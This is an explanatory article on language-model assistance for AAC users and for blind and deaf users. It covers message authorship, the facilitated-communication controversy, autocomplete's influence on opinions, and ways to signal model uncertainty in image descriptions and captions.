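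The model also affected what he talked about. It was instructed not to introduce new ideas, but he noticed it often pulled conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary. On the subway, he delayed answering a question about his research until his phone reconnected, because he knew the model would explain it well. Although he made that choice himself, it shows how a useful model can change how a person communicates even when it isn't suggesting anything.

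Weinberg helped design and build the app. Someone without those skills might have to let other people read their personal messages to set up the model.

### Can suggestions change opinions?

Large experiments with other writers suggest that predictive text can influence what people believe. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University and his colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. As Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

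Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, also at Cornell, studied this further in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had deliberately biased. After one participant typed "In my view", the AI continued with an argument that the death penalty should be illegal.

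Participants then rated their own views on a five-point scale. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who had seen biased suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had not. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward it. About three-quarters of participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

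The suggestions had a stronger effect as autocomplete than as static text. The researchers think this is partly because autocomplete leads people to include the AI's views in their own writing. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce its influence.

The researchers did not select participants for AAC use, but the results are strong evidence that suggestions can influence people while they write. AAC users have no obvious protection against this, and they see suggestions in far more of their conversations. Weinberg accepted few suggestions, but the experiments show that a rejected suggestion can still have an effect.

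The effect on AAC users could be much larger, because writing their own version takes so much effort, or much smaller, because they have years of practice at ignoring bad predictions. The experiments also used essays on political questions and deliberately biased models. Nobody has yet run a comparable test with AAC users in everyday conversation, where a bias might be as ordinary as favoring replies that accept invitations.

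Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. An AAC user could do the same before an important meeting. But in live conversation, typing the message first would use up the time that prediction is supposed to save.

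## How to tell whether a message is the user's own

When a language model helps an AAC user write a message, part of the message may be the user's and part the model's. Whether it counts as the user's own depends on four questions:

1. Did the user start it, by deciding to say something?
2. Did the user choose its content?
3. Did the user choose its wording?
4. Did the user endorse it, by understanding and approving it before the device spoke or showed it?

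A message can pass one of these tests and fail another. The first two examples below come from Weinberg and colleagues.

| Message | Started | Content | Wording | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg explains his research in Spanish and English, and the model supplies much of the phrasing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| He accepts a true and useful ending that he had not planned | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
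| A user plays a phrase that a therapist stored on the device | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A partner reads a draft on the screen, which the user then deletes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A device hears a question and answers it without the user | No | No | No | No |

*AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AAC devices already depend on words and phrases that designers or support workers choose in advance. But *Me, Myself, and My Voice* cites research in which AI writing tools changed a text's meaning as well as its style. A model could, for instance, replace a user's refusal, "I don't want to", with the less definite "I'm not sure I can".

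The user's endorsement matters most because it lets them stop a wrong message. But endorsement is weak evidence that a message is the user's own if they can't read it well or if replacing it would take two minutes of typing. Suggestions can also influence the opinions behind that endorsement.

The other questions matter more for some messages than for others. Few people care who worded a coffee order, but a surgeon asking for consent needs to know that the patient made the decision, and wedding guests may care whether the groom wrote his own speech.

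### Facilitated communication

The AAC field has faced a serious dispute about authorship before. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a disabled person who points to letters or types. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* traces it to Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, where Crossley used it with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. It attracted wide interest because it seemed to reveal unexpected abilities. One girl with a severe intellectual disability used it to ask to leave her institution and go to school, and a court gave permission. In the United States, several facilitated messages contained allegations of sexual abuse, so it became urgent to know who had written them.

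Asking the helper does not settle who wrote a message, because a helper can guide someone's hand without realising it. A blinded test avoids this problem by controlling what each person knows. In one version, a researcher shows the typist a picture of a key and the helper a picture of a cup, without letting either see the other's, and asks the typist to name the picture. If the answer is "key", the typist probably wrote it, and if it is "cup", the helper did. In another version, the typist sees an object while the helper is out of the room, then tries to name it when the helper returns.

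Griffiths and colleagues report that in blinded tests the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper. They cite several reviews, including one from 2018 that found no new evidence that the messages were the disabled person's own.

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) adopted a position statement against facilitated communication in 2018. ASHA's *A Number of Organizations Caution Against Use of FC and RPM* calls it "a discredited technique that should not be used" and says there is extensive evidence that it causes harm. ASHA also says that nobody should treat information obtained this way as the disabled person's communication. Griffiths and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association, the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence all advise against or prohibit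 the technique.

ASHA also recommends against the rapid prompting method, in which a helper typically holds up a letterboard and prompts the user. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* extends this recommendation to similar methods, such as Spelling to Communicate, because the user still depends on a helper to produce the message.

Some disability advocates reject these conclusions. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) called the statements "disrespectful and dehumanizing" and objected that ASHA had not worked with self-advocates to develop them. It also said that the evidence was incomplete or absent. This last criticism is stronger for rapid prompting, where ASHA's case rests on users' dependence on prompts and a lack of evidence that the method works. Decades of tests of facilitated communication indicate that the messages come from the helper.

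*Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* points out that support can range from holding the typist's hand to sitting nearby, and that the original aim was to withdraw it over time. If someone now types alone, that is good evidence that their current messages are their own, but it does not show who wrote their earlier ones. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that users influence the style of facilitated messages. Even if they do, style is mainly evidence about wording, while the blinded tests show who supplied the content.

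A failed test shows that the helper wrote the answer, but the disabled person may still have something to say and may be able to learn another way to communicate.

### Does the comparison apply to language models?

Griffiths and colleagues use casuistry, a method of judging a new case by comparing it with a similar one that people have already settled. They argue that a language model, or the person who sets it up, can play the same role as the helper in facilitated communication.

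They used ChatGPT to show how this could happen. In one conversation, it answered a partner's remarks with no input from an AAC user. It said rain could be cozy or gloomy, and asked whether the partner had picked the pubs for Friday's pub crawl. The conversation sounded natural but contained nothing about the user's views on rain or pubs.

In the second example, they told ChatGPT that the user was a woman from Mansfield who liked Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. It then produced a new remark each time they typed "next", such as "Man City's been on fire lately!" If a relative or carer wrote such a profile and got it wrong, the user would seem to hold opinions that someone else had guessed.

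The comparison with facilitated communication holds well when the user has not chosen the content and the partner cannot tell. It also holds if the user presses "next" without understanding the remark that follows. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish between a user who understands and chooses a generated message and one who does not. They don't claim that every device with a language model would become what they call "techno-FC".

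The comparison with facilitated communication fails when the user can select and reject suggestions without help. In facilitated communication, the helper may be guiding the same movement the typist would need to object. An AAC user with an eye tracker or a switch can ignore every suggestion and type something else. The device can also record which words the user typed and which the model supplied, whereas gentle pressure on an arm leaves no such record.

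Even another person's suggestions can be acceptable if the user makes the final choice. Frisch and colleagues note that some AAC users may want people they know well to add words to the prediction list during a conversation. Those people then contribute content, as a facilitator might, but the user chooses which words to use.

A user's selections are good evidence only if the user is able to reject suggestions. With the user's agreement, a clinician could check this in a practice session by mixing in suggestions that are plainly wrong. If a woman from Leeds rejects "I'm from Mansfield", her acceptance of other suggestions is stronger evidence that she meant them. If she accepts it, the clinician should find out whether she misread it, found it too tiring to correct, or was not really choosing.

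Children who are still learning language are a harder case, because they may not yet know what they want to say. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist asking a child about a photo. The child uses the device to answer that she felt "nervous", that the story is about "me", and that the other person is "Mom". A model could turn these three words into a fluent story, but the child would lose the chance to work out what she thought and how to say it.

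Griffiths and colleagues go too far in saying that a language model could not build a story with a child in this way, since current models can look at a photo and ask open questions about it. A model might help a child learn if it asked questions and waited for answers, but not if it finished the story itself.

### When people wrongly doubt the user

People can also mistake a competent user's own words for someone else's. In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) distinguish actual inauthenticity, where a model produces something the user did not mean, from presumed inauthenticity, where people assume this without good reason. Both work for AssistiveWare, which makes augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) apps, and Zisk writes as an AAC user. They say people often assume that someone else is behind what an AAC user says, so AI errors damage AAC users' credibility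 more than other people's.

In *Spurring innovation in AAC technology through collaborative dreaming and needs finding*, Lorah, MacNeil and colleagues interviewed 13 AAC users with developmental disabilities. One worried that even a spelling and grammar checker might make people respect a user's intelligence less, and called this "a real battle for many people with disabilities".

If a nurse assumes that AI wrote a patient's complaint of pain, she may ignore it. But if she accepts a complaint that the device made up, the patient may get the wrong treatment. Quickly asking the patient to confirm the message would reduce both risks, as she could with a speaking patient whose answer was unclear.

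Writing about facilitated communication in *Whose Voice Is It?*, Elleseff says that "presuming competence does not mean presuming authorship." On this view, when a message cannot appear without another person's help, someone must establish who wrote it before treating it as the disabled person's own. The same should apply to messages from a device that can speak without its user's approval. This principle gives no reason to demand proof of authorship from someone who types alone and occasionally picks a suggestion.

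### Bradford Smith and Grok

Bradford Smith has ALS, cannot speak, and was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's Neuralink. The implant lets him move a computer cursor by thought. In 2025 he invited questions on X and used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, to draft replies. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* quotes what he told MIT Technology Review: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

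Smith started the exchange and endorsed the replies. He said he had asked Grok to use existing text to give full answers, so at least some of the content was probably his, though Grok did much of the wording. In another case, a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, and Smith picked an AI's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He credited the AI and called the idea creative and funny. Passing it on was much like repeating a good suggestion from another friend.

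Smith took responsibility for the replies, which settled who should answer for them but not who thought of or worded them. This mattered because readers were asking what it was like to use the implant, whereas few would have had reason to care if he had been writing about football. One reply said that he was "typing this straight from my brain", and a long, polished answer could make typing with the implant seem much easier than it was.

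Tangermann also asks whether Musk could influence Smith's answers, since Musk controlled Neuralink, xAI and X. The article gives no evidence that Musk did. But Smith could approve every reply and still miss a consistent slant in Grok's drafts, because he would not see what a different model would have written.

Tangermann mentions the dashes in one reply as a possible sign of AI. Smith confirmed that he had used Grok, but punctuation alone is poor evidence because many people use dashes. It would also be unfair to doubt that a message is an AAC user's own because it is well written.

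### Measuring whether a message is the user's own

Frisch and colleagues propose several ways to evaluate AI-powered AAC. Each can help answer some of the four questions, although they do not propose them for that purpose.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users review logs of their own messages | Whether a message matched what they meant, and how much control they felt they had | Details they have forgotten, or influence they did not notice |
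| Correction rates | How often users edit suggestions or accept ones that are close enough | Whether they left an error because fixing it was too much work |
| Task success | Whether a message got its result, such as the right drink | Who chose the content and wording |
| Messages that are hard to predict | Whether users can say things the model would not guess | How much the model affects their ordinary messages |

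Asking users to review their own logs is the most direct way to study everyday conversation, because only the user knows what they meant. Weinberg did something similar in his diary, rating his control over how the app represented his "voice" at 3.94 out of 5 on average. He had helped design the app, so other users might feel less in control. Reviews would probably be more reliable on the same day, before users forget what they first intended.

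Correction rates depend partly on how much effort a correction takes, since a slow typist may accept a sentence that is only good enough. To account for this, researchers could ask users which suggestions they would have changed if editing took no effort.

Task success is easier to measure because researchers can set the goal in advance. For example, they might ask a participant to invite a friend to lunch on Thursday, then check whether the friend understood. Success shows that the system is useful, but the system could succeed while writing every word itself.

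Researchers can test hard-to-predict messages by having participants copy phrases with rare words or write something they expect the system to struggle with. Frisch and colleagues suggest this mainly to check that users can enter names, acronyms and passwords. The method could also be used as a blinded test, in which a researcher privately shows the user a made-up name. If the user passes it on, the model is very unlikely to have supplied it. That would be good evidence that the user can control the content, though it would not show who chose what earlier messages said.

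Frisch and colleagues also suggest using AI to judge whether two messages mean the same thing. This would avoid penalising a harmless paraphrase, but it requires a record of the intended message, which researchers usually lack outside the lab.

Casey Harrell's case shows why everyday ratings matter. He has ALS and a brain implant that turns his attempts to speak into words. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has used it independently for two years. According to The Register's *AI and brain-computer interface allow speechless ALS patient to work full-time*, the system was 99 percent accurate in controlled tests, but Harrell rated it 92 percent accurate in daily use. Everyday speech may have been harder to decode, or his standards may have differed from the researchers'. Either way, the lab result alone would have made errors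 seem rarer than they were for him.

### Should users tell their partners about AI help?

Partners sometimes have good reason to want to know whether a message is the user's own. A teacher marking an essay needs to know how much of it the student wrote, and someone receiving an apology may care whether the words were the sender's. Griffiths and colleagues argue that conversation depends on a shared understanding of who is authoring the messages. Partners who later discover undisclosed AI help may also start to doubt messages the user wrote alone.

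But disclosure can invite the prejudice that AAC users already face. Weinberg and colleagues note that users in an earlier study feared seeming lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI replies. Expecting disclosure would also hold AAC users to a stricter standard than other people. Lorah and colleagues point out that Google's email service has long offered predictive text, and people who accept its suggestions rarely mention it.

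Disclosing AI help also takes time. Typing "AI helped me write this" at four seconds a character would take about a minute and a half, while a stored phrase would be much faster. One of Lorah's participants had a button that said, "hang on a second, please. I'm typing what I want to say", and described it as life-changing. A similar button could let users explain AI help in their own words when they want to.

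Some users disclose AI help whether they want to or not. Weinberg's conversation partners, for example, could see the suggestions on his screen. Hiding the screen would give him more privacy but slow the conversation, because partners can reply sooner when they read along.

Automatically labeling every AI-assisted message would be a poor solution, because it would treat one accepted word the same as a whole generated reply and could make partners suspicious of both. A better rule would be to label any message that a device sends without the user's approval and otherwise leave disclosure to the user, with the same exceptions that apply to everyone, such as exams. Frisch and colleagues suggest teaching partners what AI can and cannot do and encouraging them to presume that AAC users are competent. That would put less of the burden on users.

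### What AAC users ask for

The AAC users Lorah and colleagues interviewed had concerns about authenticity and privacy but were more excited than worried. They wanted devices that were faster and learned what they were likely to say. One hoped to say anything within a second or two. Another imagined a device that would hear a question about their favourite baseball team and offer a list of teams, which would save typing but still let the user choose the answer.

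They also wanted to control when a device collected data, and to turn collection off for intimate conversations. Some worried about how a partner could consent to a device listening to them.

Zisk and Niemeijer say that experienced AAC users should have the right to weigh speed, effort and authenticity for themselves. To do that, users need to know when AI features are on, and Zisk and Niemeijer criticise companies that add such features without telling users clearly. They also point out that schools do not consistently teach AAC users to read and write, which leaves some unable to check what a model has written for them.

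ASAN's complaint that ASHA had not worked with self-advocates applies to research on AI too. Lorah's team included an AAC user who helped design the study and led most of the interviews. But only one of the 13 participants had an intellectual disability, so we can learn little from the study about what people want when they find it hard to read and approve a suggested message.

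## How a system can tell users how sure it is

To help users decide which answers to check, an app has to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and convey that estimate in a form they can act on.

A system has to estimate how sure it is and then convey that estimate to the user, and either step can fail on its own. An app can clearly announce "98 percent sure" about a wrong answer. It can also have a good estimate that never reaches the user. For example, a model may give two possible doses almost the same probability, but the screen reader speaks only one.

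### Estimating doubt from token probabilities

An app could also warn users of uncertainty based on the probabilities the model uses to choose each token (a word or piece of a word). For the blurred medicine label described earlier, "200 mg" had a probability of 55 percent and "100 mg" had 40 percent, so the app could mention both doses.

A model's probabilities are an imperfect measure of how sure it is because they depend on wording as well as facts. A word such as "the" can have a very high probability that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Different wordings can also split the probability of a single answer. Suppose a model gives "100 mg" 45 percent, "200 mg" 40 percent and "0.2 g" 15 percent. The likeliest single answer is 100 mg, but "200 mg" and "0.2 g" are the same dose, which has 55 percent in total. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated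 Image Descriptions*, by Chen, Iyer and Pavel, cites research showing that grouping answers by meaning gives a better measure of uncertainty than raw probabilities.

The probabilities can also be too high. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, explain that modern speech recognisers tend to be overconfident. One correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each token by a constant *T* before converting the scores to probabilities:

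p(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

When *T* is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. With two candidates and *T* = 2, for example, a probability of 95 percent becomes about 81 percent. Developers choose *T* by testing the model on examples with known answers, and the correction may not hold for material unlike those examples. An app tested on clear photos could still be overconfident about blurred ones.

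A model can also be confident in an answer that barely depends on the photo. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) compared answer probabilities with a measure of how much each answer depended on the image. In all six models tested, some wrong answers had a high probability but depended little on the image, so probabilities alone would not have flagged these errors.

Many apps can't use token probabilities anyway, because they run on another company's model and receive only the text.

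### Stated confidence and repeated answers

An app can prompt the model to state its confidence in an answer. But the model generates that number the same way as the rest of its answer, so the number may not match how often the model is right. If tests show that only 70 percent of answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent are right, the app should tell users 70 percent.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. This can reveal uncertainty, but it rarely reveals an error the model makes consistently. Suppose a model reads a blurred label as "200 mg" 55 percent of the time, "100 mg" 40 percent of the time and some other dose 5 percent of the time. If it is asked three times, its answers will disagree about 77 percent of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong dose 99 percent of the time, all three answers will be that wrong dose about 97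 percent of the time.

The app can also rephrase the question and ask it again. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Gemini said an outfit's clothes "don't really match" when asked "Do they match?" but called the outfit "a fairly standard casual combination" when asked "Do they go well with each other?" A user who heard both answers would know not to rely much on either.

Comparing several models can catch errors that one model makes every time. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), several models each labeled parts of an answer as hallucinated, and a majority vote set the final label for each character. The system came first in three of four languages in a competition to find hallucinations.

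A separate confidence estimate for each part of an answer is more useful than one score for the whole. If an app reports 80 percent confidence in "a small plastic bottle of ibuprofen, 200 mg", the user can't tell whether the doubt is about the bottle or the dose.

### Why two apps can make the same mistake

Many blind users already compare apps. Agreement between two apps should reassure them less if the apps tend to fail on the same images.

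Suppose two apps are each wrong on 10 percent of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of images. But if the second app is wrong on 60 percent of the images that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 6 percent. The table assumes that when both apps are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Out of 100 images | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
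| Both apps right | 81 | 86 |
| One right and one wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

A user who accepted only matching answers would cut the error rate from 10 percent to 1.2 percent in the first case but only to 6.5 percent in the second. The apps also disagree less often in the second case, so the user gets fewer warnings and may conclude that both apps are very reliable.

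The overlap can be almost complete if both apps use the same model. Be My AI ran on GPT-4o when Chen and colleagues did their study, so someone who compared its answer with ChatGPT's may have been asking the same model twice. Users often have no way to know whether two apps share a model.

Even researchers can't always tell which models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

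They compared over 350 language models in all. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. Unlike the 60 percent in the example above, this figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better apps may therefore disagree less often on the errors that remain.

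*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the same problem in 17 models, using questions about images instead of text. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 if they belonged to the same family, meaning they shared a design and training methods, and 0.53 if they did not. (A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) Statistically, the 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent ones.

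These correlations allow a rough check of the hypothetical example. If two apps each have an error rate *p*, and their errors have a correlation *r*, the share of images that both get wrong is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With *p* at 10 percent and *r* at 0.53, both apps are wrong on the same 5.8 percent of images, which is close to the 6 percent in the example. Two models from the same family are both wrong on 7 percent.

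Other studies suggest that the overlap depends heavily on which models the apps use. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between models with different architectures on college-level questions about images. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. Across four pairs of models, the rate ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent. The corresponding figures in the table above are about 5 percent for independent errors and 43 percent for overlapping ones, so both columns are realistic.

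Bugaud's tests are the closest to what blind users do because they include both ordinary questions about photos and questions that require reading text. But they did not use photos taken by blind people. A blurred label in such a photo hides the same information from every model, so the models' errors may overlap more.

Overlapping errors also limit how much an app can gain by having models vote. In one of Bugaud's tests, the best model scored 86.3 percent and a weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7, although picking the best answer to each question would have scored 95.1. Voting can even lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3 percent on legal questions, while the best one alone scored 90.5. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

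The right answer is therefore often among the candidates even when it does not get the most votes. This is a reason to tell users about the alternatives, especially if they can choose between them by touch or memory.

AI models are more likely than people to make the same mistakes as one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Reading a label is a very different task from forecasting, but a sighted friend is probably a more independent check than a third app.

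### Showing users where answers differ

Chen and colleagues tested whether blind people could use disagreements between models to find errors. Their prototype collected three descriptions of an image from each of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the nine descriptions into single facts and merged them, joining conflicting versions with "or", so a coffee table might have "a marble or glass or wood top". The prototype also produced a short summary of the models' agreements, their disagreements and the details that came from only one model.

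Fifteen blind and low-vision people took part, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. The researchers chose nine hard images. Three were of types models often misread, such as maps and charts, three were poor photos, and three called for a subjective opinion.

For each image, a participant received one description, a list of all nine, or the merged description with its summary. They had up to four minutes to point out anything incorrect, speculative or opinionated, then rated how reliable the output seemed. Each participant used each format for three images, which gave 45 readings per format.

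| | One description | List of nine | Merged, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged far more claims when they had several descriptions, and they trusted the output less. False alarms increased too, but they fell as a share of all flags, from 21 percent with one description to 17 percent with a list of several and 11 percent with a version that merged them.

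The participants also changed how they judged reliability. They most often doubted a single description because it lacked detail, but when they had several, about 95 percent of their flags came from differences between the descriptions. This sometimes misled them, because a description can omit a detail without contradicting it. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions included it.

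Chen and colleagues say the merged version produced a 4.9-fold increase in the number of unreliable claims that people identified. Nine descriptions contain more claims to flag than one, so this doesn't mean people became 4.9 times better at spotting errors. If each description included a different invented detail, someone who heard one description could catch at most one error, while someone who heard all nine could catch nine. The second person could flag several times as many errors without being a better judge, and most would be errors the first person never heard. Chen and colleagues counted flags but did not measure what share of the unreliable claims people caught.

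All nine images were hard, so lower trust was usually appropriate, and the study can't show whether trust would stay high when a description is right. As with ImageExplorer, people may simply have become more suspicious of everything, although the small share of false alarms is some evidence against this. A stronger test would also include easy images that all the models describe correctly.

The merged version also depends on another model to combine the descriptions correctly. If that model dropped the one description that gave a different dose, the user would wrongly think that all the descriptions agreed.

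Still, the participants found the idea useful. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary as their favourite format, and all 15 wanted to use the prototype again. Of the 18 images they chose themselves, 14 involved high-stakes subjects such as healthcare or navigation.

### Percentages and hedging words

The same prototype could show how many descriptions supported each version of a detail. The examples below are for the coffee table.

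| Format | What the user hears | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Marble (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini) | 5 |
| Percentage | Marble (56%) | 4 |
| No indicator | Marble or glass or wood | 4 |
| Words | Marble (moderately supported) | 2 |

Percentages are short, and one participant said screen readers handled them better, but the figure of 56 percent is easy to misread. A user may take it as the chance that the table is marble, when it means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble. Since models share errors, a detail with 100 percent support can still be wrong.

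Participants who disliked the verbal labels called them ambiguous or confusing. Ordinary hedges such as "perhaps" can also mislead, because people may take their absence as a sign of accuracy. One participant considered a chart description very reliable because it had no "suggestive language", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) examines how wording affects trust. In the first part of the study, the researchers watched six blind people read tweets with captions from Microsoft's software, after warning them that some captions would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to disprove people who thought the country's best days were over. The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption began "I am not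 really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick. Although she had heard the hedge, one participant tried to reconcile the caption with the tweet by supposing that the skateboarder was an older man.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each read ten tweets with captions in one of four styles:

- "There's an 80% chance that's a cat"
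- "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"
- "I'm really confident that's a cat"
- "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat"

When a caption did not fit the tweet, people trusted it less if the wording emphasised the chance of error (an average of 1.8 on a three-point scale) than if it emphasised the chance of being right (2.0). The emphasis made no difference to trust when the caption fitted the tweet. Stating the chance in numbers worked about as well as stating it in words.

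MacLeod and colleagues recommend wording that emphasises possible error, because all four captions that did not fit their tweets were at least partly wrong. But some of the captions that did fit were wrong too. One called two otters a bear, and another described pasta with basil as a plate of food with broccoli. The wording did not make people more suspicious of the captions that fit, and they rated these captions slightly more helpful for understanding the image, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.8. The wording seems to make people rely more on whether a caption sounds odd. Blind users already do this, and it does not help them catch plausible errors.

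The software's estimates were also poor. It reported 98 percent confidence that a photo of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse, and people in one group heard this caption with the words "There's no way I'm wrong about this." The phrase "I'm only sort of confident" covered everything up to 25 percent. It was used for a caption that the software gave a 5 percent chance of being right, where "This is probably wrong" would have been more honest.

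The captions in this experiment were one sentence long. Apps now produce much longer descriptions, and a single warning at the start would not tell the user which detail to doubt.

### Marking doubtful words in captions

Live captions leave no time to list alternatives for a doubtful word, but an app can change how the word looks. *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot test of 12 such styles with 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing students, who watched videos simulating a one-on-one business meeting. The pilot found no statistically significant differences, but it helped the team design a larger study.

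*Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017) reports both the pilot and that study, which had 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. The study compared ordinary captions with captions that marked uncertain words with italics, underlining or bold yellow text. Participants liked the idea of seeing the recogniser's confidence, but after trying it, most preferred captions without it. According to A11y Paradise's summary, 86.4 percent ranked the unmarked captions first.

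The most common complaint was that the marks were distracting. Participants also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although every style had the same error rate. This lower opinion may have been more realistic, since the captions had an average word error rate of 23.2 percent. The preference for unmarked captions doesn't show that people understood them better, and some participants said the marks made them more aware of errors.

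Distraction is a serious problem for people who already divide their attention between the captions and the speaker. In *Time Spent Viewing Captions on Television Programs* (1999), Jensema, Danturthi and Burch tracked the eyes of 23 deaf viewers, who spent about 84 percent of their time looking at the captions and 14 percent at the picture. In *Eye Movements of Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers of Automatic Captions* (2017), Rathbun, Berke and colleagues used eye tracking to compare ways of displaying a speech recogniser's confidence.

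*Helping Students Keep Up with Real-Time Captions* explains that most students in classrooms read captions more slowly than they could listen, so they often fall behind. When captions are far from the speaker, looking back and forth takes more time and effort. If a confidence mark makes students stop and think about one word, they may miss the next few.

### Do confidence scores find caption errors?

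Marks would be worth some distraction if they reliably pointed to errors. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with nine speech recognisers, including systems from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, on 90 three-minute English recordings. They flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold. For each transcript, they used the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false alarms. A live captioning system couldn't set its threshold this way, because that requires already knowing where the errors are.

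Even with this advantage, only 41 to 55 percent of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the recogniser. The flags caught 36 to 64 percent of the errors.

Suppose a recogniser writes 1,000 words and gets 60 wrong. It flags half of the errors, and half of its flags are correct. The reader sees 60 flagged words, 30 of them wrong. The other 30 errors are among the 940 unflagged words, so an unflagged word is wrong 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for captions without flags. This is an improvement, but a reader who assumes that unflagged words are correct will accept half of the errors.

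These results exclude words that the recogniser left out, because a missing word has no confidence score. If a doctor says "do not take this with alcohol" and the captions drop "not", the system has no word to mark as uncertain.

Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 hearing people to correct German transcripts while listening to the audio. The participants reduced the word error rate by 47 percent when no words were marked, 48 percent when about 4 percent were marked, and 45 percent when 13 to 21 percent were marked. The differences were not statistically significant.

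The editors in the experiment could hear the audio and compare every word with it, so they needed the marks less than a deaf reader would. But a deaf reader would find it harder to tell which marks were false alarms. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much marks would help deaf readers, but the poor accuracy of the scores would affect anyone.

### Keeping warnings useful

Each warning takes the user's time. If a description takes 20 seconds to hear, nine of them take three minutes, which may be reasonable for an insurance document but not for a can of soup. Thirteen of the 15 participants in the study by Chen and colleagues said the full list contained too much information. A screen reader presents the descriptions one after another, so listeners had to remember the first while hearing the ninth. The merged version removed most of the repetition, but some participants still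 found its detail overwhelming.

Frequent warnings also lose their effect. In the transcript experiment, when about 4 percent of words were marked, the odds that a participant would change a marked word were 2.64 times those for an unmarked one. When 13 to 21 percent were marked, there was no significant difference. Of the sixteen participants who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had started to ignore them.

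A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it can't help the user decide which one to check. One blind Twitter user interviewed by MacLeod and colleagues considered the confidence statements the least useful part of the captions, because he already knew a computer had written them.

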